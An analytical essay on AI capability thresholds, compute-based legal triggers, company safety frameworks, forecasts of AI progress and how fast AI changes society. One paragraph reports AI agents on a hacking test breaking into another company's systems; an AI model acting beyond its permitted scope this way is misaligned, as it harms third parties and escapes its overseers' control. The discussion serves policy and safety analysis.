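The trial is a useful check on the thresholds because it tested models of about the same generation as Claude Opus 4. Anthropic first applied its stronger biology protections with that model, in May 2025, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the lower threshold. In the trial, the models gave novices no significant advantage in laboratory work. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 announcement from the UK government's technology department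 (DSIT), was more worrying. It said that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach. The two findings are compatible, since AI could help people with particular tasks but fail to get them through a whole series of tasks, which may be what a weapon requires.

We can infer little about Opus 5.5 from either finding, because it is more than a year newer than the models in the trial. A similar trial with current models would be much more informative than another round of exam questions.

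A threshold that usually triggers safeguards too early can still be worth having. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A safeguard that prevented a one-in-a-thousand chance of $200 billion in damage would be worth $200 million on average, even though it would seem unnecessary 999 times out of 1,000. So a year without severe harm after a model reaches a threshold does not show that the threshold was in the wrong place.

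In cybersecurity, AI's abilities have advanced unevenly. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. An attacker must do both, as well as get into the target and avoid its defenders. AISI makes the same point about its own results in a passage Mathur quotes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

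Models below the highest danger threshold have also caused harm. Earlier in 2026, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's hacking tests broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical, was not involved. Nobody was misusing the agents, so a threshold focused on malicious users would not have covered the incident. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards.

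In late November, an AI-assisted attack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and many online benefit services were still down on the fifth day, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The government has not said who was responsible. We can't count the attack as evidence for or against any company's threshold without knowing which model the attackers used and what it contributed.

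The safeguards may protect for only a few months, because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its protections. The Decoder reported from AISI's figures that, on a set of cyber tasks, open-weight models matched the best closed models of four to five months earlier. In 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. If the gap stays at four to five months, an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Astra would appear in January or February 2027. But AISI warns that its comparison can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the more recent jumps in ability.

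### Computing power as a trigger in law

Laws mostly use a simpler trigger, the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

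California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Each company chooses its own capability thresholds.

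A developer can estimate the computation before training begins, which is the main advantage of this trigger. For a standard language model, a common approximation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of words or word-pieces in the training text

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on 15 trillion word-pieces would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold. An outside auditor can check the operation count much more easily than a claim about biological expertise. The threshold also spares small developers, who can't afford to train such large models.

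The weakness of a computation limit is that computation doesn't directly measure ability or danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If efficiency triples each year, a rate Anthropic uses as an example in its policy, a model that takes twice SB 53's limit to train today could be matched by one trained below the limit in about eight months. A small model trained on specialised biological data might be more dangerous than a large one that knows little biology. A company can also make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer, and neither law counts that computation.

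Changing the limit can't solve both problems, because lowering it makes regulators examine more harmless models and raising it makes them miss more models that are efficient but dangerous. Computation works better as a reason to test a model than to ban it, and both laws largely use it that way. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reporting at 10²⁶ operations, but the government has since rescinded the order.

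### The White House accord and Amodei's proposal

In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026), the administration uses "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, so the accord's title doesn't refer to a capability threshold.

Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines apply whatever the companies' models can do. This avoids arguments over whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the deadlines don't become stricter when a much more dangerous model appears.

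In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed something closer to a capability trigger, a law under which companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, unlike the signatories of a well-known 2023 open letter.

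A company would lose less progress than the length of the wait suggests, because staff could keep using the older model. If the older model makes research 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one would make it 2 times as fast, a 75-day wait would lose the company only about 11 days of progress at the new speed. If the new model would make research twice as fast as the older one does, the company would lose about 37 days. The rule would therefore slow a company most after a big jump in ability, when evaluators most need time.

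Much depends on what counts as "much stronger". Anthropic finished training three models between July and October, and a company that improves its models in small steps could argue that none was much stronger than the one before. Lawmakers could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a wait, instead of with its immediate predecessor.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Established companies can afford evaluators more easily than newcomers can. But the waiting rule would mostly bind companies that already have a very strong model, so it seems a poor way to keep newcomers out.

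### Whether to fix thresholds in advance

The most detailed survey of expert opinion on these questions is *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI. In September and October 2024, the researchers invited 379 experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The 166 who took part came from government, business, universities and civil society.

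| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies should add safeguards when a model exceeds a capability threshold | 1.23 |
| Current tests of models make capability thresholds hard to set and apply | 1.21 |
| Training computation alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
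| It is unclear which safeguards are adequate for which abilities | 1.13 |
| Companies should pause if they exceed a capability threshold and lack adequate safeguards | 0.83 |
| Some thresholds should use training computation | 0.28 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts disagreed most about using computation. Respondents outside the private sector mostly agreed that it could identify models that need closer examination, with an average of 0.79, while private-sector respondents averaged −0.17. The private-sector figure probably comes from only about 12 people, since all the private-sector averages that Schuett and colleagues report in this comparison are multiples of one-twelfth.

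Schuett and colleagues also never asked survey respondents directly whether thresholds are a good idea, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are. A parallel public consultation had 45 participants. Of those who discussed thresholds based on computation, 26 wanted them used only alongside other kinds of threshold.

Nearly everyone in the survey rejected letting companies alone set the thresholds, yet companies largely set the biology and cyber thresholds themselves today. This strengthens the case for fixing thresholds in advance, because a company can judge a danger more honestly before it has a finished product to sell. By the time OpenAI had to judge Astra, it had already spent heavily on training the model, and its rivals were releasing new ones every few weeks. A definition from April 2025 at least made it harder for OpenAI to decide that Astra's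 abilities didn't matter. Setting thresholds early also gives a company time to build safeguards, as OpenAI began to do for biology in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High level.

The main argument against danger thresholds is that nobody knows early enough what to measure. AISI meant its Zero Energy test to last for months, but the first Astra models it tested broke in. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped committing to particular tests because they could miss new risks or be too cautious. It later dropped fixed lists of safeguards for future models because it considered them too rigid. Publishing a test also gives companies a reason to train for it, which makes a high score weaker evidence of the underlying ability.

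The drawback of flexible thresholds is that a company can change them as its models approach them. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 and its threshold for automated research in April and July. It gave reasons for each change, and improving a definition is worthwhile. But an outsider can't easily tell whether a company changed a threshold to correct it or because the change was convenient, especially when the same company writes the definition, runs the tests and sells the model.

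Competition also weakens fixed thresholds. Anthropic used to promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what its rivals did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, arguing that if a careful company stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. Google can likewise accept a model as safe enough partly because similar models with weaker protections are already public. Each position makes sense for a single company, but if every company reasoned this way, protections across the industry could fall to the level of the weakest company's.

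A law could specify who makes the decision without specifying the tests. Anthropic recommends in its own policy that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Under such a law, regulators could replace a test as soon as it became inadequate for newer models, and a company could not lower its own standard. Regulators would need staff who understand the evidence and access to unreleased models, and they would have to work quickly, since OpenAI took less than four weeks to decide on Astra.

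## How earlier expectations about the next model turned out

Since at least 2023, people have expected the next generation of language models to bring large effects. Several generations have arrived since then, so we can compare those expectations with what happened.

### The pause letter and GPT-5

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, asked every AI laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They questioned whether society should risk a flood of propaganda, the automation of all jobs and the loss of control of civilisation.

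No major laboratory paused, and Musk announced his own AI company that July. By the end of 2024, several companies were selling models stronger than GPT-4, and none had caused mass unemployment or a loss of control. The signatories wanted time to prepare and gave no date for any of these effects, so the letter wasn't a failed forecast. But "more powerful than GPT-4" was a poor threshold because it covered both the slightly better models of 2024 and today's models, whose time horizons are several hundred times as long as GPT-4's few minutes.

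Expectations for GPT-5 were more specific. Before OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025, chief executive Sam Altman compared it to an expert with a doctorate in every subject. Many people expected a big step towards AGI, Lovely recalls in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, a Slovenian translation of an MIT Technology Review article. But technical faults spoiled the launch, and OpenAI cut off its older models without warning, then quickly restored them. GPT-5 got the best scores on benchmarks, but many users thought it was worse for everyday work.

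White House adviser David Sacks said that the predictions of doom had been wrong, and Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said that events had effectively disproved the idea that AGI was imminent.

GPT-5 was ahead of the earlier trend in METR's measurements of time horizons. If time horizons had kept doubling every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes in February 2025, the best model in August would have reached a little under an hour and a half, but GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes. It probably seemed like a small step because OpenAI had already released much of the progress since GPT-4 in other models, such as o3. Thirteen months after GPT-5's launch, AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem.

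### The AI Futures Project's revisions

*AI 2027* allows a better test because it includes many dated predictions, and its forecasts have been revised publicly. In its storyline, the leading company has a "superhuman coder" in March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. The superhuman coder threshold is similar to the Automated Coder (AC) threshold but somewhat harder to meet.

*AI 2027* described faster progress than its authors' median forecasts. Scott Alexander, a co-author, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project. The group kept the original date because Kokotajlo still thought 2027 was the most likely year, and because changing the story would have been annoying. Alexander suggested treating the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning that only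 about one future in five would go faster.

| Published | Threshold | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | March 2027 in the storyline; Lifland's median was 2030 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo's median: 2028 |
| December 2025 | AC | Medians: late 2029 (Kokotajlo), 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | AC | Medians: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | AC | Medians: November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) |
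| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Medians: end of 2028 (Kokotajlo), about 2030 (Lifland) |
| November 2026 | SAR | "Likely" in 2027 (all authors) |

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its forecasting model. The new model's date for full coding automation was about three to five years later than the old one's (*AI Futures Model*, 2025). With Lifland's settings the difference was five years, and most of it came from better modelling rather than from AI progress falling short. About two of those years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. Slower growth in computing power and staff, the need for computing power to run experiments, and new parameter values each added about a year.

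The forecasters' own views changed less than the model's forecast did. Lifland had distrusted the old model, which forecast a superhuman coder in December 2028, and had himself expected one in 2030.

Like The Independent, other news outlets often compared the new medians with the old storyline. The confusion was understandable, since the group had put 2027 in the storyline's title. In Japan, 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (2026) reported that the group had pushed its forecasts for AGI and superintelligence back about four years from 2027. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's, did mention that 2027 had been only the "most likely" date and that other members of the team expected a later one. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog wrote that a delay from 2027 to 2031 had made them lose some trust in its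 forecasting, and Kokotajlo again explained that the medians had been later than 2027 from the start.

The delay lasted about three months. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project made its AC medians one to two years earlier, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than it expected. Kokotajlo now estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a 4-month doubling time, the lower requirement alone makes the date about 6 months earlier (log₂ 3 × 4 ≈ 6.3), which is roughly a third of the change in his median.

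The August update was smaller. The group added two methods of forecasting an AC: its coding-uplift method and one based on AI companies' revenue. With Kokotajlo's estimates, both gave dates close to the one from the time-horizon method. This agreement made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. However, he had chosen the inputs for all three methods, and Lifland and colleagues admit that they may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views.

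The August medians also may not be directly comparable with earlier ones. From August, all the forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, the group had not been clear about whether its forecasts allowed for a deliberate slowdown.

### How closely events have followed *AI 2027*

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened so far. For each numerical prediction, they estimated how fast actual progress was relative to the scenario. Overall, they estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

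The scenario came out in April 2025, 21 months before the start of 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become about 32, so the events of January 2027 would happen in December 2027. Superintelligence, which arrives at the end of the scenario, would move to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the two forecasters expected the events of the scenario's final year to run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

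The grade depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By August, with more data, the group was estimating 70–90%.

Many of the descriptive predictions also held up. The scenario has companies advertising agents as personal assistants in mid-2025 and struggling to get people to use them, which is roughly what happened. But *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* acknowledges that the race was closer than predicted, with the top American companies within about two months of each other, while the scenario's fictional leader was three to nine months ahead. The predictions for mid-2026 were less accurate. China had not, as far as the group knew, merged its AI projects into one, and the leading American companies had not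 reached the level of security the scenario described.

Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mainly from benchmark scores and data centre construction. The group's own estimate of uplift, which measures how much AI speeds up AI development, was only 17% of the prediction. One of the forecasters replied that AI companies' revenue had since risen from 80% of the predicted level to above it. Revenue is a good sign that customers find AI useful, but it doesn't show how much AI helps researchers.

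In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's findings at Anthropic that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario. An estimate less than a year earlier had put it far behind. Some of this change could be real, since AI improved a lot during 2026, but such a large shift in so little time suggests that at least one of the estimates was badly wrong. The group had also graded itself partly against its own guess of how much AI was helping in early 2025, and it later lowered that guess.

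A grade based on benchmarks, chips and revenue would also not reflect the gap Naam found between the scenario and real work inside OpenAI and Google.

### FutureSearch's dissent

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, helped write the *AI 2027* forecast for superhuman coders but disagreed with its dates from the start. In *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025) expected the main developments "much later" than the scenario did, though they saw a significant chance that superhuman coders would arrive soon.

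They had three main reasons. Experiments take weeks or months to produce results, and both researchers and programmers need a lot of context about their organisation. Companies might prefer to earn money from consumers instead of devoting most of their resources to AI for their own use. A slower process would also give the US government more time to intervene.

The argument about commercial incentives has held up worst. Automated research is now central to Anthropic's plans, and revenue has helped pay for it. The argument about experiments is still plausible, because METR's published findings leave out the analysis of bottlenecks. On government, the White House has so far obtained voluntary commitments, which have not stopped anyone from training a model. The dispute over dates is still open, since the storyline's superhuman coder isn't due until March 2027.

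### Why November surprised the forecasters

Even under Kokotajlo's August assumptions, the 1.7-fold acceleration that METR's findings implied had less than a 4% chance of happening. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected only a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

These misses may be smaller than they look. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's total speed-up were as low as 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it would have sped up progress by a factor of 1.24 (1 + 0.8 × 0.3), which is inside Greenblatt's range. At METR's central estimate, however, AI is adding between two and five times as much progress as Greenblatt expected.

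In a preliminary analysis, Lifland and colleagues considered both wrong parameter values and flaws in the model's structure. One of their main candidates concerns coding by AI that is close to the AC threshold. If AI able to do all the coding would make research four times as fast, then under the old model, AI halfway to that point would already make it twice as fast (√4 = 2). The December revision reduced the benefit at the halfway point. This correction accounted for the largest part of the December delay, and METR's result suggests that it may have gone too far.

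Another possibility is that AI already had better research taste than the group assumed. There was some evidence for this in August, when Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste, but only on tasks with checkable answers.

The model's inputs may also have been out of date. In August, Halstead said that the group had not updated its figures for computing power and staff since December, and that he now expected more investment. He also mentioned a rumoured "pretraining overhang", which could make progress in 2026 faster than the trend. If so, AI would account for less of the acceleration.

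Tadepalli (2026) makes a similar argument in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, although he had earlier largely confirmed METR's findings. He thinks a likely cause of the acceleration is growth in computing power for experiments, as opposed to training. If AI caused only 40% of Anthropic's acceleration, AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.4 instead of 1.7. The model's forecast would still have been too slow, but by much less.

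Tadepalli also points out that METR studied only AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often think AI will lack data from other fields, and METR's findings shouldn't change their minds about that.

### Forecasts that were too early or too late

Anthropic made the best-known prediction that now looks too early. In March 2025, it told the White House's science policy office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. A Redwood Research post about the prediction argued that it was unlikely to come true. Reaching such AI by early 2027 would have required time horizons to double in less than a month, when a doubling time of about 5.5 months seemed more realistic.

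METR's latest figure is 3.6 months, so the sceptic was much closer than Anthropic but still expected slower progress than there was. The prediction has a few months left. Current models may be as good as a Nobel Prize winner in mathematics, but they failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for ordinary research work, so Anthropic would be right about most fields only if models made a very large jump.

Experts asked about particular tests have more often underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters each gave AI less than a 10% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. The researchers who predicted in late 2024 that AI would solve a famous open problem around 2054 were wrong by a much larger margin.

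Older forecasts based on computing power also underestimated the pace of progress. Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report estimated how much computing power it would take to match the human brain. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives its median as 2053, which Davidson brought forward to 2043 by adding the effect of AI on research. Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of computing were close, but the forecast was wrong because it assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year. The actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% annual growth multiplies efficiency by 3.7, while 200% multiplies it by 243.

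Cotra's more recent forecast shows that people can also overcorrect. On 14 January 2026, her median prediction for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was about 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. METR then estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. On 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called her software forecasts much too conservative. But METR's figure in November was 27 hours, very close to her original median. METR used harder tasks for the new measurement, so the two figures may not be exactly comparable. Even so, the January forecast seems to have been better than she thought in March.

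During 2026, a forecaster who wrote a Redwood Research post on software tasks also went from expecting slightly slower progress than in 2025 to expecting considerably faster progress.

### How far to trust a date for the next generation

These forecasters did reasonably well at predicting measurements about a year ahead. Cotra's median was off by about an eighth, and *AI 2027* got the pace of its measurable predictions right to within about a third. The forecasters did much worse at predicting when AI would reach a threshold that nobody can measure directly. Between December and August, Kokotajlo's expected wait for an AC fell from nearly four years to 15 months, although fewer than eight months had passed.

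In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz argues that many forecasters should have changed their minds months before METR's report, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing the acceleration. The group's three revisions in 2026 are weak evidence that it reacted too slowly, since all of them moved the date earlier. If forecasters respond fully to each piece of evidence, their next revision should be about as likely to move the date later as earlier. The evidence is weak because chance alone would produce three moves in the same direction a quarter of the time.

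The forecasters' ranges have been more reliable than their medians. In August, Lifland's median for an AC was January 2030, but his 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. An AC in late 2027 would surprise someone who remembered only the median, though it falls within Lifland's range. A company or government that used the full range would have had some reason to prepare for 2027 before METR published anything.

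The failed predictions since GPT-4 are stronger evidence against confident forecasts than against cautious ones. Suppose there have been five new generations since then, and a forecaster gave each an independent 50% chance of having a very large effect. The chance that none of them would have one was then about 3%, so the forecaster was probably overconfident. If the forecaster had given each generation a 10% chance, that figure would have been 59%. The record therefore gives little reason to dismiss a 10% chance for the next generation, and if the effect is a catastrophe, 10% is more than enough to justify preparing for it.

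## Whether crossing a threshold changes society, and how fast

A model can reach a threshold in tests and change very little outside them. A large effect on society requires four more things:

- The ability works in real conditions.
- It is cheap enough, and enough people can get it.
- Organisations change how they work to make use of it.
- No remaining step that needs a person or a physical process holds up everything else.

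Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton researcher whose July 2026 keynote appeared in AI as Normal Technology, has studied the first of these. His team measured reliability separately from accuracy by checking whether an agent gets the same task right every time, handles small changes, detects its own failures, and makes only mistakes that people can undo. Across models that three leading companies released over about two years, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only 5 or 10 percentage points. These models came before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the gap may have narrowed since. However, the newer models also fell short in Epoch AI's test of real work.

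High prices and restricted access can also delay societal effects. The agents that OpenAI's median researcher uses would cost more at customer prices than most employers pay a person. Most companies could not have reorganised around Claude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic restricted access to it.

Reorganising can take longest. When electricity reached factories, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric one and changed nothing else, which didn't work well. Narayanan says it took 40 years to develop a better arrangement, with power delivered wherever it was needed and the factory laid out around the assembly line. The new arrangement also required new ways of training and hiring workers, and new labour laws.

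### How one slow step limits the whole

Suppose AI makes 90% of a ten-hour job instant and the rest takes as long as before. The job now takes one hour, so it goes ten times as fast, and no further improvement in the AI's share of the work can make it go any faster. In general, if AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast,

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

| Share of the job that AI does | Speed-up if AI does it ten times as fast | Speed-up if AI does it instantly |
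|---|---|---|
| One-third | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Half | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was about a third of software engineers' work to begin with. The rest was deciding what to build, testing it, maintaining it and taking responsibility for it. By that estimate, software projects would go at most 1.5 times as fast if coding took no time.

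The table also shows why steady progress could have a sudden effect. Raising AI's share of a job from 50% to 90% multiplies the maximum speed by five, and raising it from 90% to 99% multiplies it by another ten. A forecast based only on the earlier speed gains would therefore underestimate the later ones.

A slow step limits how long each project takes more than how many projects people can finish. Clinical trials, for example, often need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. If finding a promising drug takes another five years, AI that found one instantly would shorten the process by only a quarter to a third. But if AI found ten times as many promising drugs, and there were enough patients and money to test them all, ten times as many could eventually reach the market each year, though patients would see little difference for the first decade.

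### The case that no threshold is decisive

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the term doesn't imply a small effect. They expect the change to be slow because better methods have an effect only after companies turn them into products and people learn to use them. Organisations, professions and laws then have to adapt, which is the slowest stage. A better model directly speeds up only the first part of this process.

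*AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, May 2025) contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb, whose explosion was unmistakable and had an immediate effect on the war. It predicts that AGI will have no such clear arrival or immediate effect, and that a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act differently. It also distinguishes a model's capability from its power, which depends on what people let it do. For example, a model might be capable of running a company but have no access to a bank account.

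Software development is the most direct test of their view, because it has already passed a threshold that many people expected to be decisive. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan recalled that a year earlier, people had hoped or feared that output would explode and engineers would become obsolete once AI could write nearly all the code. Many companies have since basically reached that point. They still need engineers, and they release software only moderately faster. It isn't clear that the software has become much better for its users.

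This is good evidence against treating "AI writes all the code" as a decisive threshold. It is weaker evidence about AI that can also decide what to build, because these companies didn't have such AI. If METR is right that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, Anthropic's experience also differs from theirs.

Narayanan also points to occupations that survived despite predictions that automation would eliminate them. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said a decade ago that radiologists would be practically extinct in five years, but their numbers have grown. AI came close to matching human translators nearly a decade ago, and translators' employment has stayed roughly stable. Cash machines made it cheaper to open bank branches, which created more work for tellers. But the number of tellers in the United States later fell as customers moved to online banking, so the extra demand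 created by lower costs may protect an occupation for years but not permanently.

Forecasts that skip these steps have a poor record. In his interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk recalls that in 2017 someone now famous in Silicon Valley pointed at a green field and said robots would be building skyscrapers there in 18 months.

### Acemoglu's estimate

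In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu calculated how much AI would raise productivity over ten years. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it relied on studies of much weaker AI, but the method still helps to show where economists disagree. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique, gives the central formula:

productivity gain = share of the economy in affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

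Acemoglu used one study to estimate that AI could help with about 20% of tasks, and another to estimate that using it would be worth the cost in 23% of those. That left 4.6% of the economy. Experiments had found savings in labour costs of about 27%, and labour made up a little over half of the total cost, so the average saving was about 14.4%:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

The result was a gain of about 0.66% over the whole decade, or less than 0.07% a year.

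Each of these inputs would probably be higher today. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, not language models, and AI can now help with many tasks that it could not do in 2023. If AI instead affects half of the economy's tasks, is worth using in 75% of them, and saves 40% of the cost, the formula gives 15%. Goldman Sachs assumes the same eventual gain for the United States, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Labor Disruption* (2026). The formula's results can therefore differ by a factor of more than 20, depending on the inputs.

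*Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu left out the most important ways AI could affect the economy. The formula covers a one-time saving on existing tasks, so it can't represent AI that invents new products or keeps speeding up science. But even if the 15% gain arrived within ten years, it would add only about 1.4 percentage points to annual growth, far less than any growth-based definition of transformative AI requires.

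Acemoglu still expects modest effects. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026) quotes him as expecting net job losses from AI of "less than, say, 2-4%" over the next five years.

### If AI does the reorganising

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that the changes in their historical examples were slow because people had to do all the adapting. People had to redesign factories for electric motors, but an AI as good as the best engineers, managers and lawyers could do this kind of work itself. It could study how a company works, connect its old computer systems, write down what experienced staff know, and draft the regulatory paperwork. Thousands of copies could do this for thousands of companies at once. If an established company refused, a new company built entirely around AI could take its customers.

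If this is right, the ability to adapt an organisation is a decisive threshold, and we could infer little from earlier progress about the speed of change afterwards. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique posted on LessWrong, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that the labour market may still be recognisable in 2035 but argues that gradual early effects don't show that AI will be like earlier technologies. In *Import AI 455*, Jack Clark (2026) expects AI to automate AI research from end to end and thinks this would lead to a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future". Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has seen more of the evidence than most people but also has an interest in the outcome.

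How much AI could shorten the delay depends on how much of the delay is work that AI could do. Suppose an industry would need 20 years to adapt: 12 to redesign its work and retrain its staff, 5 to build and replace equipment, and 3 to change the law. If AI made the redesign and retraining ten times as fast, they would take a little over a year, and the whole process would take about 9 years. If all 20 years were redesign and retraining, the delay would shrink to 2 years.

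Much of the delay between crossing a threshold and society changing may come from things AI can't speed up. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post on the blog technologik, lists court cases, legal compliance, old computer systems, cultural adjustment and political opposition, and complains that people dismiss them by vaguely citing competitive pressure. A court would still take months to hear a case even if AI could write the legal argument in minutes.

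Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) that an AI can't remove limits outside itself by improving its own design. They also think some of these limits should stay. Narayanan predicts that even when AI can do every task that people can specify, people will still do the hard-to-specify work between tasks. He welcomes this because it would give people regular chances to check what the AI is doing.

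That prediction depends partly on what companies do. A company that pays people to check its AI will be slower than a rival that doesn't, so it will be tempted to stop unless the law, its insurers or its customers require the checks. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that regulation may be necessary. They also concede in *AGI is not a milestone* that recursive self-improvement could have some sudden effects, and they want early warning systems for it. In September, Narayanan said that fully automated self-improvement is arguably a more important target for regulation than thresholds based on computing power, superintelligence or harm.

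Slow adoption delays AI's benefits more than its dangers. Someone who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers doesn't need the hospital to adopt anything. Attackers may also work in small groups that can reorganise in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their guide that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader can accept one and reject the other. The safety argument depends on people being able to keep control of AI even if its goals aren't quite what its developers intended.

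### Whether current models are already enough

If organisations are the main source of delay, current models might be enough to cause large effects that haven't happened yet. Narayanan took this view in his keynote, saying that AI's economic potential "is already there" and that people would gradually remove the barriers to using it even if models stopped improving. He expects this to take a couple of decades.

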